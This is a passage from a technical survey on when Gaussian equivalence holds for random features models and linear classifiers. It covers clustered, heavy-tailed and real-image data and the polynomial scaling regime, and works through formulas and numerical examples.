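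The domain of Gaussianity requires the $d\times N$ matrix of trained weights, with one column per neuron, to have its largest singular value at most of order $1/\sqrt d$. Keeping every individual weight small does not guarantee this. For example, if all the weight is on the first neuron and spread evenly over its $d$ inputs, each entry is only of order $1/\sqrt d$, but the score is the product of $\sigma'(w_1\cdot x)$ and a Gaussian variable, and this product is not Gaussian. The proof also requires $\mathbb E[\sigma'(G)]=\mathbb E[G\sigma'(G)]=0$, which excludes the ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent. Saeed and Montanari impose this condition for convenience, and their simulation with the hyperbolic tangent, 200 samples and 30 inputs still agreed with the Gaussian model.

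An $\ell_1$ penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, sets some weights exactly to zero. It is neither strongly convex nor smooth, so Hu and Lu's theorem does not cover it. Saeed and Montanari require only that the penalty change at a bounded rate with the weight vector. The $\ell_1$ penalty meets this condition when divided by $\sqrt p$, the scaling that keeps it comparable to the loss. One still has to check that enough weights remain nonzero for none of them to dominate.

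Max-margin classifiers choose the weight vector $a$ of length 1 that separates the two classes by the widest margin. This margin depends on the worst sample rather than an average, so it is not a training error in the sense of the theorem. A margin $\kappa$ is achievable when some $a$ makes the average of $\max(0,\kappa-y\,a\cdot\phi)$ zero, but universality of that average does not rule out a few samples violating the margin. Saeed, Montanari, Ruan and Sohn later proved universality for max-margin classifiers.

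Deep random features come from a network with several random, frozen layers and a trained output layer. The linear-plus-noise rule then applies once per layer. Scale the activation so that $\mu_0=0$ and $\mu_1^2+\mu_*^2=1$, and let $W_k$ be the weights of layer $k$. The covariance of the features follows the recursion

$$\Sigma_k=\mu_1^2\,W_k\Sigma_{k-1}W_k^\top+\mu_*^2I,\qquad\Sigma_0=I,$$

which has the same form as Fan and Wang's layer-by-layer rule for the spectrum. After $L$ layers, the part of the features that is linear in the input is $\mu_1^LW_L\cdots W_1x$, with a share $\mu_1^{2L}$ of the variance. For the sign activation, $\mu_1^2=2/\pi$, so the share is 64% after one layer, 41% after two and 26% after three. In the proportional limit, everything else acts as noise for the output layer. Additional random layers therefore weaken the usable signal and add to the ridge penalty that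 the activation supplies.

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, solved a Gaussian model general enough for such networks. The teacher and student each apply their own fixed feature map to the data, and the maps enter the error formulas only through covariances. For deep random features, these are $\Sigma_L$ and the covariance between the features and the input. Solving the Gaussian model does not show that the real features have the same errors. Saeed and Montanari's theorem does not depend on how the features arose, so it would apply to any depth once someone verifies the domain of Gaussianity and the tail condition. For random features, they verified these conditions only for a single random layer.

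## Inputs that are not Gaussian: mixtures, heavy tails and real datasets

The theorems for random features assume that inputs are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere, but real inputs rarely are. Handwritten digits fall into ten clusters, photographs vary far more along a few directions than along the rest, and financial returns contain extreme values that a Gaussian would practically never produce. To isolate the effect of the data, most studies of these cases replace the network with a model that is linear in a vector $x$ with $d$ entries. This vector can be a raw image or the output of a fixed feature map.

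### When one Gaussian is enough for clustered data

A Gaussian mixture is the standard model of clustered data. Each input belongs to one of a fixed number of clusters, and within cluster $c$ it is Gaussian with centre $m_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$. Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, let a teacher with weights $\beta$ produce the label from $\beta\cdot x$ and some noise, and computed the errors of the student with the replica method, without a formal proof. They found that a single Gaussian gives the same training and test errors under these conditions:

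- the teacher is uncorrelated with the cluster centres, so that $\beta\cdot m_c\to0$ for every cluster, and this remains true after multiplying by certain matrices built from the covariances and the penalty;
- all clusters have the same covariance $\Sigma$;
- the penalty is a ridge penalty, and neither the loss nor the teacher changes if one flips the signs of prediction and label together, which holds for the squared and logistic losses.

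The equivalent Gaussian has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, so the centres drop out. The labels contain no information about which cluster an input came from, so training puts almost no weight on the few directions that separate the clusters. A teacher drawn at random produces such labels automatically, because its overlap with any fixed centre is only of order $1/\sqrt d$.

If there is no penalty and the training loss has a unique minimiser, the shape of $\Sigma$ also has no effect. Multiplying all inputs by an invertible matrix changes the fitted weights but not the predictions, so we can take $\Sigma$ to be the identity. The largest sample size at which a hyperplane can separate two classes is therefore the same for the mixture as for an isotropic Gaussian. For purely random labels, it is $n=2d$.

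For the squared loss with $n>d$, no penalty and a linear teacher with noise variance $\tau^2$, Pesce and colleagues obtain the training error

$$\tau^2\Big(1-\frac dn\Big),$$

even if the clusters have different covariances. The test error is less forgiving. Suppose that half of the inputs have covariance $2I$ and the other half are so short that they are practically zero. The average covariance is $I$, and for one Gaussian with that covariance the excess test error is $\tau^2d/(n-d)$. The short inputs teach the student nothing, however, so it learns from $n/2$ samples and its excess error is $\tau^2d/(n-2d)$. At $n=4d$ the two values are $0.33\,\tau^2$ and $0.50\,\tau^2$. Strongly unequal covariances are one of the two ways to break universality that Pesce and colleagues identify.

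The other is a teacher that correlates with the cluster centres. For two equally likely clusters at $m$ and $-m$, both with covariance $I$, their result for ridge regression can be rearranged into

$$\frac{n}{n-\eta^2d}\Big[\tau^2+(1-\eta)^2\|\beta\|^2+(1-\eta)^2(\beta\cdot m)^2\,\frac{1-2\eta-\|m\|^2\eta^2}{(1+\|m\|^2\eta)^2}\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the fraction of a typical teacher weight that ridge regression recovers on average, ranging from 0 for a huge penalty to 1 for no penalty. Only the last term depends on the clusters. In one of their simulations, $n=1.2d$ and the penalty gives $\eta=\tfrac12$. For a noiseless teacher with $\|\beta\|=\|m\|=1$, the formula gives a test error of 0.32 when $\beta$ is perpendicular to $m$ and 0.28 when it points along $m$.

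Whether this counts as a failure depends on which Gaussian is used for comparison. Pesce and colleagues use the covariance within a cluster, $I$, but the full mixture has covariance $I+mm^\top$. Substituting that matrix into the ridge regression formula for Gaussian data gives exactly the same last term. For the squared loss with a linear teacher, a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the whole dataset therefore still predicts the error. The Gaussian prediction of Pesce and colleagues also failed for the logistic loss, where matching the full covariance is not enough in general.

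### Random labels on real images

Pesce and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10. They passed the images through a random layer and labelled the outputs with a random teacher. With a vanishing penalty, the training and test errors of ridge and logistic regression followed the curves for an isotropic Gaussian, including the peak of double descent. With larger penalties, ridge regression on CIFAR-10 and logistic regression on MNIST followed the prediction for a Gaussian with the same covariance as the layer's outputs.

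They then replaced the random layer with other transformations, or left it out. For raw CIFAR-10 images, wavelet features and structured orthogonal projections, the training error of unpenalised least squares still matched $\tau^2(1-d/n)$, but the test error clearly deviated from its predicted value. They suspect that the clusters in these data have unequal covariances, which a random layer evens out.

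The agreement of the training errors is only weak evidence of universality, because the expected training error is $\tau^2(1-d/n)$ for any inputs that span all $d$ dimensions. Least squares fits a linear teacher exactly, so the only error left is the part of the noise that lies outside a $d$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional space of samples. The test errors are stronger evidence, and they agreed only after the random layer.

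Even those agreements are weak evidence about actual classification tasks, because a random teacher's labels are uncorrelated with the clusters by construction, whereas a digit's true label is the name of its cluster. Federica Gerace and colleagues had earlier proved that, in the extreme case where the labels are coin flips, the training loss on a Gaussian mixture equals that on a single Gaussian.

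Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition*, trained a random features model on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, with $p=d=3{,}072$, and gradually changed the labels from random to true while keeping the images fixed. The gap in test error between the network and its linear-plus-noise surrogate widened as the labels became more correlated with the images. To separate the effect of the labels from other peculiarities of photographs, they added Gaussian noise to the pixels. The network and surrogate then agreed when the correlation was weak, but differed again as the labels approached the true ones.

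### One Gaussian per class

If the labels depend on the clusters, one can replace each class by its own Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* that this leaves the training error unchanged, however the labels depend on the class. The main assumption is the domain of Gaussianity condition, applied to each class separately. It is a central limit theorem: for every weight vector that training may choose, the score of an input from that class must be close to Gaussian.

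One illustration of the result uses a conditional generative adversarial network, which turns Gaussian noise and a class label into an image. The network was trained on Fashion-MNIST, and its images were passed through a random layer with 1,176 neurons. Logistic and ridge regression then classified the images as belonging to odd or even classes. A mixture of ten Gaussians reproduced the training and test errors of both methods. The inputs were generated images rather than the original photographs, but the labels did depend on the classes.

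One cannot check the assumption from the data alone, because it concerns the weights that training will choose. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, found a model in which one can decide the matter exactly. An input with label $y=\pm1$ is a sum over $d$ fixed directions,

$$x=\sum_{k=1}^d(y\,s_k+e_k)\,v_k ,$$

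where the $e_k$ are independent, symmetric and of variance 1. Only the first few factors are informative, meaning that $s_k>0$, and their directions are perpendicular to those of the other factors. Mai and Liao proved that the classification errors match those of the corresponding two-Gaussian mixture if and only if $e_k$ is Gaussian for every informative factor. The distributions of the uninformative factors do not matter. A classifier spreads its weight on these over many directions, so the central limit theorem applies, but it has to concentrate on the few informative ones.

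Suppose there is one informative factor, with $s_1=\sqrt2$, and the classifier has found the direction $v_1$ and uses the sign of $y\sqrt2+e_1$. If $e_1$ is a standard Gaussian, the classifier is wrong on 7.9% of inputs. If $e_1$ is instead $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the sum always has the sign of $y$, so the classifier is never wrong, even though each class has the same mean and covariance as in the Gaussian case.

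The squared loss again behaves differently. Mai and Liao show that a classifier trained with the squared loss on the factor data has the same accuracy, on any given test set, as one trained on the Gaussian mixture. The classifier therefore cannot adapt to the actual distribution of the informative factors. Its error rate on fresh factor data still differs from the error rate of the mixture-trained classifier on fresh mixture data, because the test scores on factor data are not Gaussian. The universality of the squared test error does not extend to the share of misclassified inputs.

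Earlier work had proved that the squared loss is optimal for Gaussian mixtures in this limit. With $n=800$, $d=200$ and two informative factors, the logistic loss did not beat it on Gaussian data. When Mai and Liao made one of the factors a coin flip, the logistic loss was more accurate than the squared loss with the best possible penalty, so the Gaussian theory would have led to the wrong choice of loss.

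### The distribution of a fresh prediction

Yaakoubi and colleagues extend this picture beyond linear factors. They approximate the score of a fresh input as $x\cdot\hat\theta\approx x\cdot\mu+\alpha z$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ and $\alpha z$ is noise. The noise has nearly the same variance for every input because the random fluctuation of the fitted weights spreads over all directions. Only the projection $x\cdot\mu$, which contains what the model has learned, can make the score non-Gaussian.

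To compute the errors one needs $\mu$ and $\alpha$. They come from a system like the one for Gaussian features, with the same Moreau envelope and the same parameter $\gamma$. Let $\omega=x\cdot\mu+\alpha z$ be the score, and let $f$ be the pull of a training sample on its own prediction, as before. With the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$, the new equation is

$$\lambda\mu=\mathbb E[f\,x].$$

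For Gaussian inputs, integration by parts reduces this vector equation to a few scalar ones. For other inputs, one has to average over the actual distribution of $x$ and $y$.

The equation also shows why a failure can go unnoticed under the squared loss. For the loss $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$, the pull is $f=(y-\omega)/(1+\gamma)$, which is linear in $y$ and $\omega$. The average $\mathbb E[f\,x]$ then contains only products of two variables, so the second moments of the data determine it. For the absolute error $|y-t|$, the pull is $(y-\omega)/\gamma$ clipped to $[-1,1]$, and how often it is clipped depends on the whole distribution of the score.

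This is why the Gaussian surrogate failed in Yaakoubi and colleagues' simulation with 30 two-peaked features and 50 samples as soon as the loss included some absolute error. Their prediction, which retains the shape of $x\cdot\mu$, agreed with the simulations. A sum of 30 independent two-peaked entries with similar weights would already look nearly Gaussian, so the visibly non-Gaussian scores mean that the fitted weights were concentrated on a few features. If the teacher's weights are spread evenly over hundreds of features, the surrogate's error should be much smaller.

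Gaussian universality also breaks down on MNIST with the true labels. Each class was a mixture of two digits, 3 and 6 in one and 4 and 7 in the other. The scores on raw pixels were clearly not Gaussian. Neither predictions that assumed Gaussian scores nor an experiment on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the images matched the actual performance. The corrected formula matched both the distribution of the scores and the performance. This is stronger evidence against Gaussian universality than the random-teacher experiments are for it, because it uses the images' true labels.

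The corrected formula rests partly on a conjecture that the convex Gaussian min-max theorem has a counterpart for non-Gaussian data, in which one of the two random vectors comes from the actual distribution of the inputs. The equations for $\mu$ and $\alpha$ require this conjecture, but the split of the score into $x\cdot\mu$ and Gaussian noise requires only that the fluctuations of the weights be Gaussian. The equations agree with results obtained by other methods in two cases. For ridge regression they reproduce the formula from random matrix theory, and for linear factor mixtures they reduce to the equations that Mai and Liao proved by leaving out one sample at a time.

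The derivation also assumes that every smooth function of an input concentrates around its average. This rules out heavy tails and clusters of very different spread, like the short and long inputs in the example above.

### One dominant direction

The linear-plus-noise surrogate can fail even when the inputs are Gaussian. Demir and Doğan study inputs with covariance $I+s\,uu^\top$, where $u$ is a unit vector. The variance along $u$ is $1+s$, and $s$ grows with $d$. The label is a function of $\xi\cdot x$ for another unit vector $\xi$. The alignment $u\cdot\xi$ measures how closely the direction that determines the label matches the direction of largest input variance.

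Let $r_j$ be the correlation between $w_j\cdot x$, the input of neuron $j$, and $\xi\cdot x$. In the Hermite expansions of the activation and the target, the degree-$k$ terms contribute an amount proportional to $r_j^k$ to the covariance between the neuron's output and the label. Without a spike, $r_j$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, so each quadratic contribution is of order $1/d$, and the vector of all $p$ contributions has length of order only $1/\sqrt d$. This also shows why the curved part of the activation is useless for prediction in the proportional limit. With a spike and perfect alignment, $r_j$ rises to about $\sqrt{s/d}$, and the vector has length of order $s/\sqrt d$. The quadratic part therefore begins to matter when $s$ is of order $\sqrt d$. At $d=400$ and $s=20$, a typical correlation is 0.22, compared with 0.05 without the spike.

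The student can also learn a nonlinear function of the single direction $u$. A quadratic function of $u\cdot x$ has only one coefficient to estimate, unlike a general quadratic function of the inputs, and the large variance along $u$ makes its effect detectable.

Demir and Doğan prove that the random features model has the same errors as a noisy polynomial model that keeps the first few Hermite terms of the activation and replaces the rest with independent noise. The more strongly the neurons correlate with the label, the more terms one has to keep. They also show that the original linear surrogate is enough if every $r_j$ stays of order $1/\sqrt d$. But the theorem covers only odd activations and spikes that grow more slowly than $\sqrt d$. By the count above, the nonlinear contributions vanish in the limit for such spikes, so the evidence for a nonlinear advantage is numerical.

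With $d=400$, $s=\sqrt d$ and perfect alignment, the linear surrogate gave the wrong test error for a ReLU network and a ReLU target, while the polynomial model matched the simulations. The surrogate was good enough for a hyperbolic tangent network on the same target, because that activation has no quadratic term. When the target was a hyperbolic tangent, the surrogate was good enough for the ReLU network but not for the hyperbolic tangent network. A nonlinear term helps only if the activation and the target both contain it. Demir and Doğan also varied the alignment and compared the best linear activation with the best cubic one. The two had nearly the same error up to an alignment of 0.3, and the cubic activation was clearly better above 0.6.

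The polynomial model also tracked the network on CIFAR-10 photographs, from random labels to true ones. Photographs have more than one dominant direction, so the theory does not strictly apply to them, but it gives a plausible reason why random features beat linear regression on images, which is impossible under the isotropic theory.

### Features with infinite variance

Matching means and covariances presupposes that the covariance exists. For some distributions it does not. Suppose the entries of $x$ are independent and symmetric, with

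$$\mathbb P(|X|>t)\approx C\,t^{-k}\qquad\text{for large } t,$$

where $0<k<2$. Such entries have infinite variance, and the largest of $d$ of them is comparable to the sum of all the others, however large $d$ is. No central limit theorem with a Gaussian limit applies to the score.

*Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, October 2026) derives the errors of linear regression with a general convex loss on data with i.i.d. heavy-tailed entries, for $n$ proportional to $d$. It finds a different universality class, in which the limiting error depends on the distribution of the entries only through the tail index $k$ and the tail constant $C$, which replace the mean and the variance. In simulations with $d=256$, entries from stable, Pareto and Student-t distributions with the same $k$ and $C$ gave the same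 errors, as predicted.

The theory for heavy-tailed inputs is much harder to write down than the Gaussian theory. With Gaussian features, the data have the same average effect on every weight, and a few numbers describe that effect. With heavy tails, the few training samples with an extreme value in entry 17, for example, largely determine weight 17, while different samples determine weight 18. Each weight is then the solution to its own random one-dimensional problem, and the unknown in the equations is a probability distribution over functions. The derivation uses the replica method and is not rigorous. It also treats regression on the entries themselves, and nobody has yet derived a similar law for a random layer applied to them.

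Heavy-tailed features make typical predictions more accurate but large errors more likely. As $n/d$ grows, the median prediction error falls like $(n/d)^{-1/k}$, compared with $(n/d)^{-1/2}$ for Gaussian features. For $k=1$, a hundred times more data makes the median error a hundred times smaller instead of ten times, because a training sample with an extreme entry determines the corresponding weight almost exactly. But a new input may have an extreme entry in a different coordinate, which magnifies any remaining error in that coordinate's weight. The probability that the error exceeds a fixed threshold therefore falls only like $d/n$, whereas for Gaussian features it falls exponentially.

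Earlier exact results on heavy tails mostly concerned elliptical data, where one random number multiplies all of a sample's entries. Given that number, the sample is Gaussian, so a Gaussian theory still works if one averages over it. Takanami and colleagues compared the two kinds of data for a learner that knows how the data were generated, with sample lengths following the same distribution in both. The learned weights were always less accurate for the elliptical data, because the large values are concentrated in a few samples instead of spread over many directions. The difference disappears to leading order when $n$ is much larger than $d$.

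### Why Gaussian formulas fit so many real learning curves

Despite these failures, several groups have reported that Gaussian formulas work on real data. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues gave numerical evidence in 2021 for features from trained networks. They and others also found, as Pesce and colleagues recount, that the Gaussian formula for ridge regression matched the learning curves of some simple real datasets.

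The most demanding test is in *More Than a Toy*, by Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022). They used ResNets, a family of deep image networks, both with random weights and after training on a large image collection. They used the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights as features, and fitted ridge regression to the true labels on datasets such as CIFAR-100 and Food-101. The regression performed well on CIFAR-10, misclassifying 6.7% of the test images, compared with 4.3% after training the whole network further.

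To predict the test error from the training data, they used generalised cross-validation, a method from the 1970s:

$$\text{test error}\;\approx\;\frac{\text{training error}}{\big(\frac\lambda n\operatorname{Tr}G\big)^2},$$

where $G$ is the resolvent. The prediction was accurate over a wide range of sample sizes and penalties, while bounds based on the norm of the weights could even get the direction wrong, rising with more data as the test error fell. Wei and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the test error whenever the feature matrix obeys a certain law of random matrix theory.

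This success does not require Gaussian scores. In ridge regression, the training residual of sample $i$ is $\lambda G_{ii}$ times its residual when the model is fit without it. If the diagonal entries of $G$ are all nearly equal, we can replace each with their average, then square and average the residuals to get the formula. The inputs therefore only need to have similar influence on their own predictions. Images can meet this condition even if they form clusters and the labels depend on the clusters. Elliptical data with heavy tails do not, because a sample scaled up by a large factor has far more influence on its own prediction than the other samples have on theirs.

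Generalised cross-validation also needs less information than a full learning-curve theory. It uses the training error and eigenvalues computed from the data, whereas the Gaussian formulas require the true covariance and the true target. Wei and colleagues found that the sample covariance converges slowly to the true one, so even its eigenvalues are hard to extrapolate.

The reports of success and failure are therefore compatible. The successes with a single Gaussian mostly involve the squared loss, for which second moments can suffice, or labels from a random teacher, which are unrelated to the clusters. The MNIST failure involves true labels and a prediction that depends on the whole distribution of the scores. For logistic regression on labels that follow the classes, Dandi and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiment obtained a match with ten Gaussians and a random layer in front of them.

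## When samples and width grow faster than the input dimension

Gaussian equivalence can fail even when the inputs are exactly Gaussian. It does so once $n$ and $p$ grow faster than $d$, which is what a random features model needs in order to learn more than the linear part of its target. Polynomial scaling lets $n$ and $p$ grow like powers of $d$, here with the hidden layer still random. (Trained networks at $n$ of order $d^2$ have a theory of their own.)

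### Learning one degree at a time

Hu and colleagues computed the errors of ridge regression for arbitrary powers, with inputs and first-layer weights uniform on spheres. Split the target into parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, let $F_k^2$ be the power of the degree-$k$ part, and let $\ell$ be the smaller of the two exponents of $n$ and $p$, rounded up. The model learns every part of degree below $\ell$ perfectly and nothing of degree above $\ell$. Counting label noise of variance $\tau^2$, the result is

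$$\text{test error}\;\to\;F_\ell^2\,B+(F_{>\ell}^2+\tau^2)(1+V),$$

where $F_{>\ell}^2$ is the total power above degree $\ell$. At $\ell=1$ this is Mei and Montanari's formula. When $n$ and $p$ are both of order $d^\ell$, even the functions $B$ and $V$ are the old ones. One only has to replace $d$ by $d^\ell/\ell!$, the approximate number of degree-$\ell$ coefficients, $\mu_1$ by the degree-$\ell$ Hermite coefficient $\mu_\ell$, and $\mu_*$ by $\mu_{>\ell}$, the size of everything of higher degree in the activation.

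The formulas for zero penalty therefore carry over. For the ReLU at $\ell=2$, $\mu_2^2\approx0.080$ and $\mu_{>2}^2\approx0.011$. The ratio $\mu_{>2}^2/\mu_2^2$ is 0.14, compared with 0.36 for $\mu_*^2/\mu_1^2$ in the proportional limit, so the ridge penalty that the activation itself adds is weaker. The table below gives values for a very wide network. Its last column assumes $F_2^2=1$, noise of variance 1 and no parts of higher degree.

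| $n$ in units of $d^2/2$ | bias $B$ | variance $V$ | excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With far fewer than $d^2$ samples but far more than $d$, the excess error is 1, because the model has learned the linear part and nothing of the quadratic one. As samples are added, the error rises slightly before it falls. Hu and colleagues explain that this kind of bump can appear at $n=d^\ell/\ell!$ for every $\ell$, when the penalty is small and the noise is strong. At $d=100$, the first three of these sample sizes are 100, 5,000 and about 167,000. The learning curve is shaped like a staircase, with flat stretches between these sizes where more data hardly help.

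Width works in the same way. If $p$ is much smaller than $n$, the error is that of the best possible output weights, as if the data were unlimited. If $p$ is much larger than $n$, it is the error of the infinitely wide network. Hu and colleagues summarise this as

$$R(n,p)\approx\max\{R(n,\infty),\,R(\infty,p)\},$$

where $R$ is the test error. The approximation breaks down near $p=n$, where the familiar peak appears and diverges as the penalty goes to zero. Suppose that $n$ and $p$ are both of order $d^{1.5}$. The linear part is then already learned and the quadratic part is out of reach, so for fixed $p$ the excess error starts at $F_{>1}^2$, climbs to the peak at $n=p$ and comes back down to $F_{>1}^2$.

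A width equal to a large constant multiple of $n$ is therefore as good as any higher power of $n$. A narrow network can occasionally do better. In the example above with $n=d^2/2$, a network with $p$ between $d$ and $d^2$ has an excess error of 1, because it doesn't fit the quadratic part and its few weights average out the noise. The very wide network has an excess error of 1.08, which would rise to 3.8 with noise of variance 4, while the narrow network's would stay at 1. With the best penalty for each $n$ and $p$, these reversals disappear and the error only falls as $n$ or $p$ grows.

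The theorem requires the activation to have nonzero Hermite coefficients up to degree $\ell$. The ReLU meets this condition for $\ell=1$ and $\ell=2$ but not for $\ell=3$, because its cubic coefficient is zero. A shifted ReLU such as $\max(t-\tfrac12,0)$ has nonzero coefficients at every degree. The theorem also treats the target's coefficients from degree $\ell$ upwards as random. Hu and colleagues conjecture that any fixed target behaves the same way, and their simulations support this. At $d=50$, with a cubic polynomial activation and a cubic polynomial target that depended on a single direction, the average errors over 100 runs followed the formula, both for $n$ and $p$ of order $d^2$ and for $n$ and $p$ of order $d^{1.5}$.

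### Why squared losses preserve the equivalence

Hu and colleagues also proved that a Gaussian model has the same limiting errors. They build it by expanding the activation in polynomials of the inputs and of the weights, then replacing all of these polynomials with independent Gaussian variables that have the same means and variances. With ten inputs, for example, the model draws 55 independent numbers to replace the quadratic terms, which the ten inputs fully determine.

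It works because ridge regression depends only on the sizes of correlations. When $n$ is of order $d^2$, we can compare the neurons' outputs on pairs of inputs, as we did for the spectrum in the proportional limit. The linear correlations form an $n\times n$ matrix of rank $d$, whose nonzero eigenvalues are of order $n/d$. These grow without bound, so the model fits the linear part exactly despite a fixed penalty. The quadratic correlations fluctuate by about $1/d$, which gives eigenvalues of order $\sqrt n/d$, a constant. They therefore have the same role that the linear correlations had in the proportional limit. The same estimate for the cubic correlations gives $d^{-3/2}\sqrt n$, which vanishes, so everything from degree three upwards acts as independent noise.

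The errors then reduce to traces of resolvents, which Hu and colleagues computed with the kind of block matrix Mei and Montanari had used. Its entries are now dependent polynomials of degree $\ell$, but removing one neuron or one sample at a time still leads to the same equations. At $d=50$, the singular values of the real and the Gaussian feature matrices followed the same density. Generalised cross-validation also remains accurate at every power.

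This argument depends on using the squared loss in both training and testing. The squared training loss gives an explicit formula for the weights, and the squared test loss depends only on second moments. Hu and colleagues warned in 2024 that the equivalence would not hold in general for other losses.

### Two quadratic targets with the same covariances

Wen and colleagues showed how it fails, beginning with an example that has no neurons in it. Let the features be all the degree-2 Hermite polynomials of a Gaussian input, namely $(x_i^2-1)/\sqrt2$ for each $i$ and $x_ix_j$ for each pair. There are $d(d+1)/2$ of them, all uncorrelated and of variance 1. One can arrange the weights in a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix $M$, so that the prediction becomes

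$$f(x)=\frac{x^\top Mx-\operatorname{Tr}M}{\sqrt2}=\sum_{i=1}^d m_i\,\mathrm{He}_2(g_i),\qquad \mathrm{He}_2(t)=\frac{t^2-1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Here the $m_i$ are the eigenvalues of $M$ and the $g_i$, the coordinates of $x$ along its eigenvectors, are independent standard Gaussian variables.

Two targets of this form can have very different distributions even when both satisfy $\sum_i m_i^2=1$. In the spread-out target, every eigenvalue is $\pm1/\sqrt d$, and the central limit theorem makes $f(x)$ nearly Gaussian. The target $\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x)$, where $u$ is a unit vector, has one eigenvalue equal to 1 and the rest zero, so it has a shifted chi-squared distribution however large $d$ is. The fourth moment is $3+12\sum_i m_i^4$, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable. At $d=50$, it is 3.24 for the spread-out target and 15 for $\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x)$.

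The Gaussian surrogate does not capture this difference. It replaces the features with $d(d+1)/2$ independent standard Gaussian variables, and either target with a weighted sum of them whose weight vector has length 1. All such weight vectors are equivalent up to a rotation, so the means and covariances of the features and target are the same in both cases, and the surrogate matches them correctly.

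For noiseless labels, ridge regression recovers a fraction $\alpha$ of the target's weight matrix plus an error matrix whose largest eigenvalue vanishes. The error is therefore spread out, and its contribution to the prediction is Gaussian whatever the target is:

$$\hat f(x)\approx\alpha f_*(x)+r\,z,$$

where $f_*$ is the target, $r$ the length of the error and $z$ a standard Gaussian variable independent of $f_*(x)$. For the spread-out target the whole prediction is Gaussian. For $\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x)$ it retains the chi-squared component $\alpha\,\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x)$. In the proportional limit $\alpha$ would be zero and this component could not appear.

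For example, $n=0.4\,d^2$ gives four samples for every five features. With a vanishing penalty, $\alpha=0.8$ and $r=0.4$, so the mean squared error is $(1-\alpha)^2+r^2=0.20$ for both targets. However, the prediction has the wrong sign on 14.8% of inputs for the spread-out target, as the Gaussian surrogate predicts, and on 16.8% for $\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x)$. The chi-squared target lies within 0.71 of zero on 84% of inputs, compared with 52% for a Gaussian one, so the noise flips its sign more often.

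### Squared and non-squared losses in a network

In a random features model, Wen and colleagues compared two targets at $d=50$ with 1,250 samples ($n/d^2=0.5$), ReLU neurons and a penalty of $10^{-3}$. The first was the single-index target $1+2\,\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x)+\mathrm{He}_3(u\cdot x)$. The second had quadratic and cubic parts of the same power, but with random coefficients spread over all the polynomials of those degrees. They trained with the squared loss or the hinge loss, and tested with the squared loss or the 0-1 loss, which counts misclassified inputs.

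The Gaussian model makes the same prediction for both targets. This prediction was correct for the random polynomial under all four combinations of losses, but for the single-index target only when both losses were squared. After training with squared loss, it failed for the 0-1 test loss, for the reason in the example above. After training with hinge loss, it failed even for the squared test error, because the fitted weights themselves then depend on the shape of the scores' distribution. The Gaussian model also failed in the proportional limit with two-peaked features and absolute error. There the features had to be non-Gaussian from the start, whereas here the inputs are Gaussian and a simple target is sufficient.

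### Keeping the label's direction

The repair is to leave alone the few directions on which the label depends and replace only the rest. For a single-index target with direction $u$, the conditional Gaussian equivalent model gives neuron $j$ the output

$$\mu_0+\mu_1\,(w_j\cdot u)\,(u\cdot x)+\mu_2\,(w_j\cdot u)^2\,\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x)+\text{Gaussian part},$$

and computes the label from the same $u\cdot x$. The Gaussian part is independent of $u\cdot x$. It contains the linear and quadratic responses to all other directions, with their correct covariances, and independent noise of size $\mu_{>2}$ on each neuron.

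Only the $\mathrm{He}_2$ term is new. Each coefficient $(w_j\cdot u)^2$ is about $1/d$, so the vector of $p$ coefficients has length of order $\sqrt p/d$. When $p$ is of order $d$, this length vanishes, so we can drop the term. When $p$ is of order $d^2$, the length stays of constant order, even though the term contributes negligibly to any single neuron.

A label that depends on $s$ directions requires keeping $s(s+1)/2$ quadratic terms, so three directions require six. If the label depends only on spread-out polynomials of degree two or more, no terms need to be kept and the model reduces to the ordinary Gaussian one. In mixed cases, where one eigenvalue of a quadratic target dominates and the others are spread out, one keeps the dominant direction and makes the remainder Gaussian.

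The model is still solvable because, once the $s$ retained coordinates of every sample are fixed, the rest is Gaussian, and the convex Gaussian min-max theorem reduces training to an optimisation over order $s^2$ unknowns. Its predictions matched the experiments where the Gaussian ones had failed. In another test, Wen and colleagues asked when a random features classifier can fit all its training labels, using $d=50$, $n=0.45\,d^2$, single-index labels with logistic noise and 60 trials per setting. The boundary between success and failure was close to the conditional model's prediction, while the Gaussian model's prediction was wrong. For purely random labels the threshold was $p=n/2$, the same ratio as for a hyperplane and isotropic Gaussian inputs.

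The classifiers can also have curved boundaries. For labels equal to the sign of $\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x)$, the true boundary consists of the two hyperplanes $u\cdot x=\pm1$. With $d=30$ and $n=2.5\,d^2$, the conditional model accurately described how the network's classification changed along $u$. In the proportional limit, the network would effectively be a linear classifier, so it could not learn two parallel boundaries.

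### A proof in two phases

Wen and colleagues proved that the conditional model has the same limiting training and test errors as the network. Like Hu and Lu, they swap one sample at a time, but they go through the dataset twice. In the first pass, they replace all terms of degree three or higher with Gaussian variables. In the second, they do the same with the quadratic terms outside the label's directions. The linear terms outside these directions are already Gaussian.

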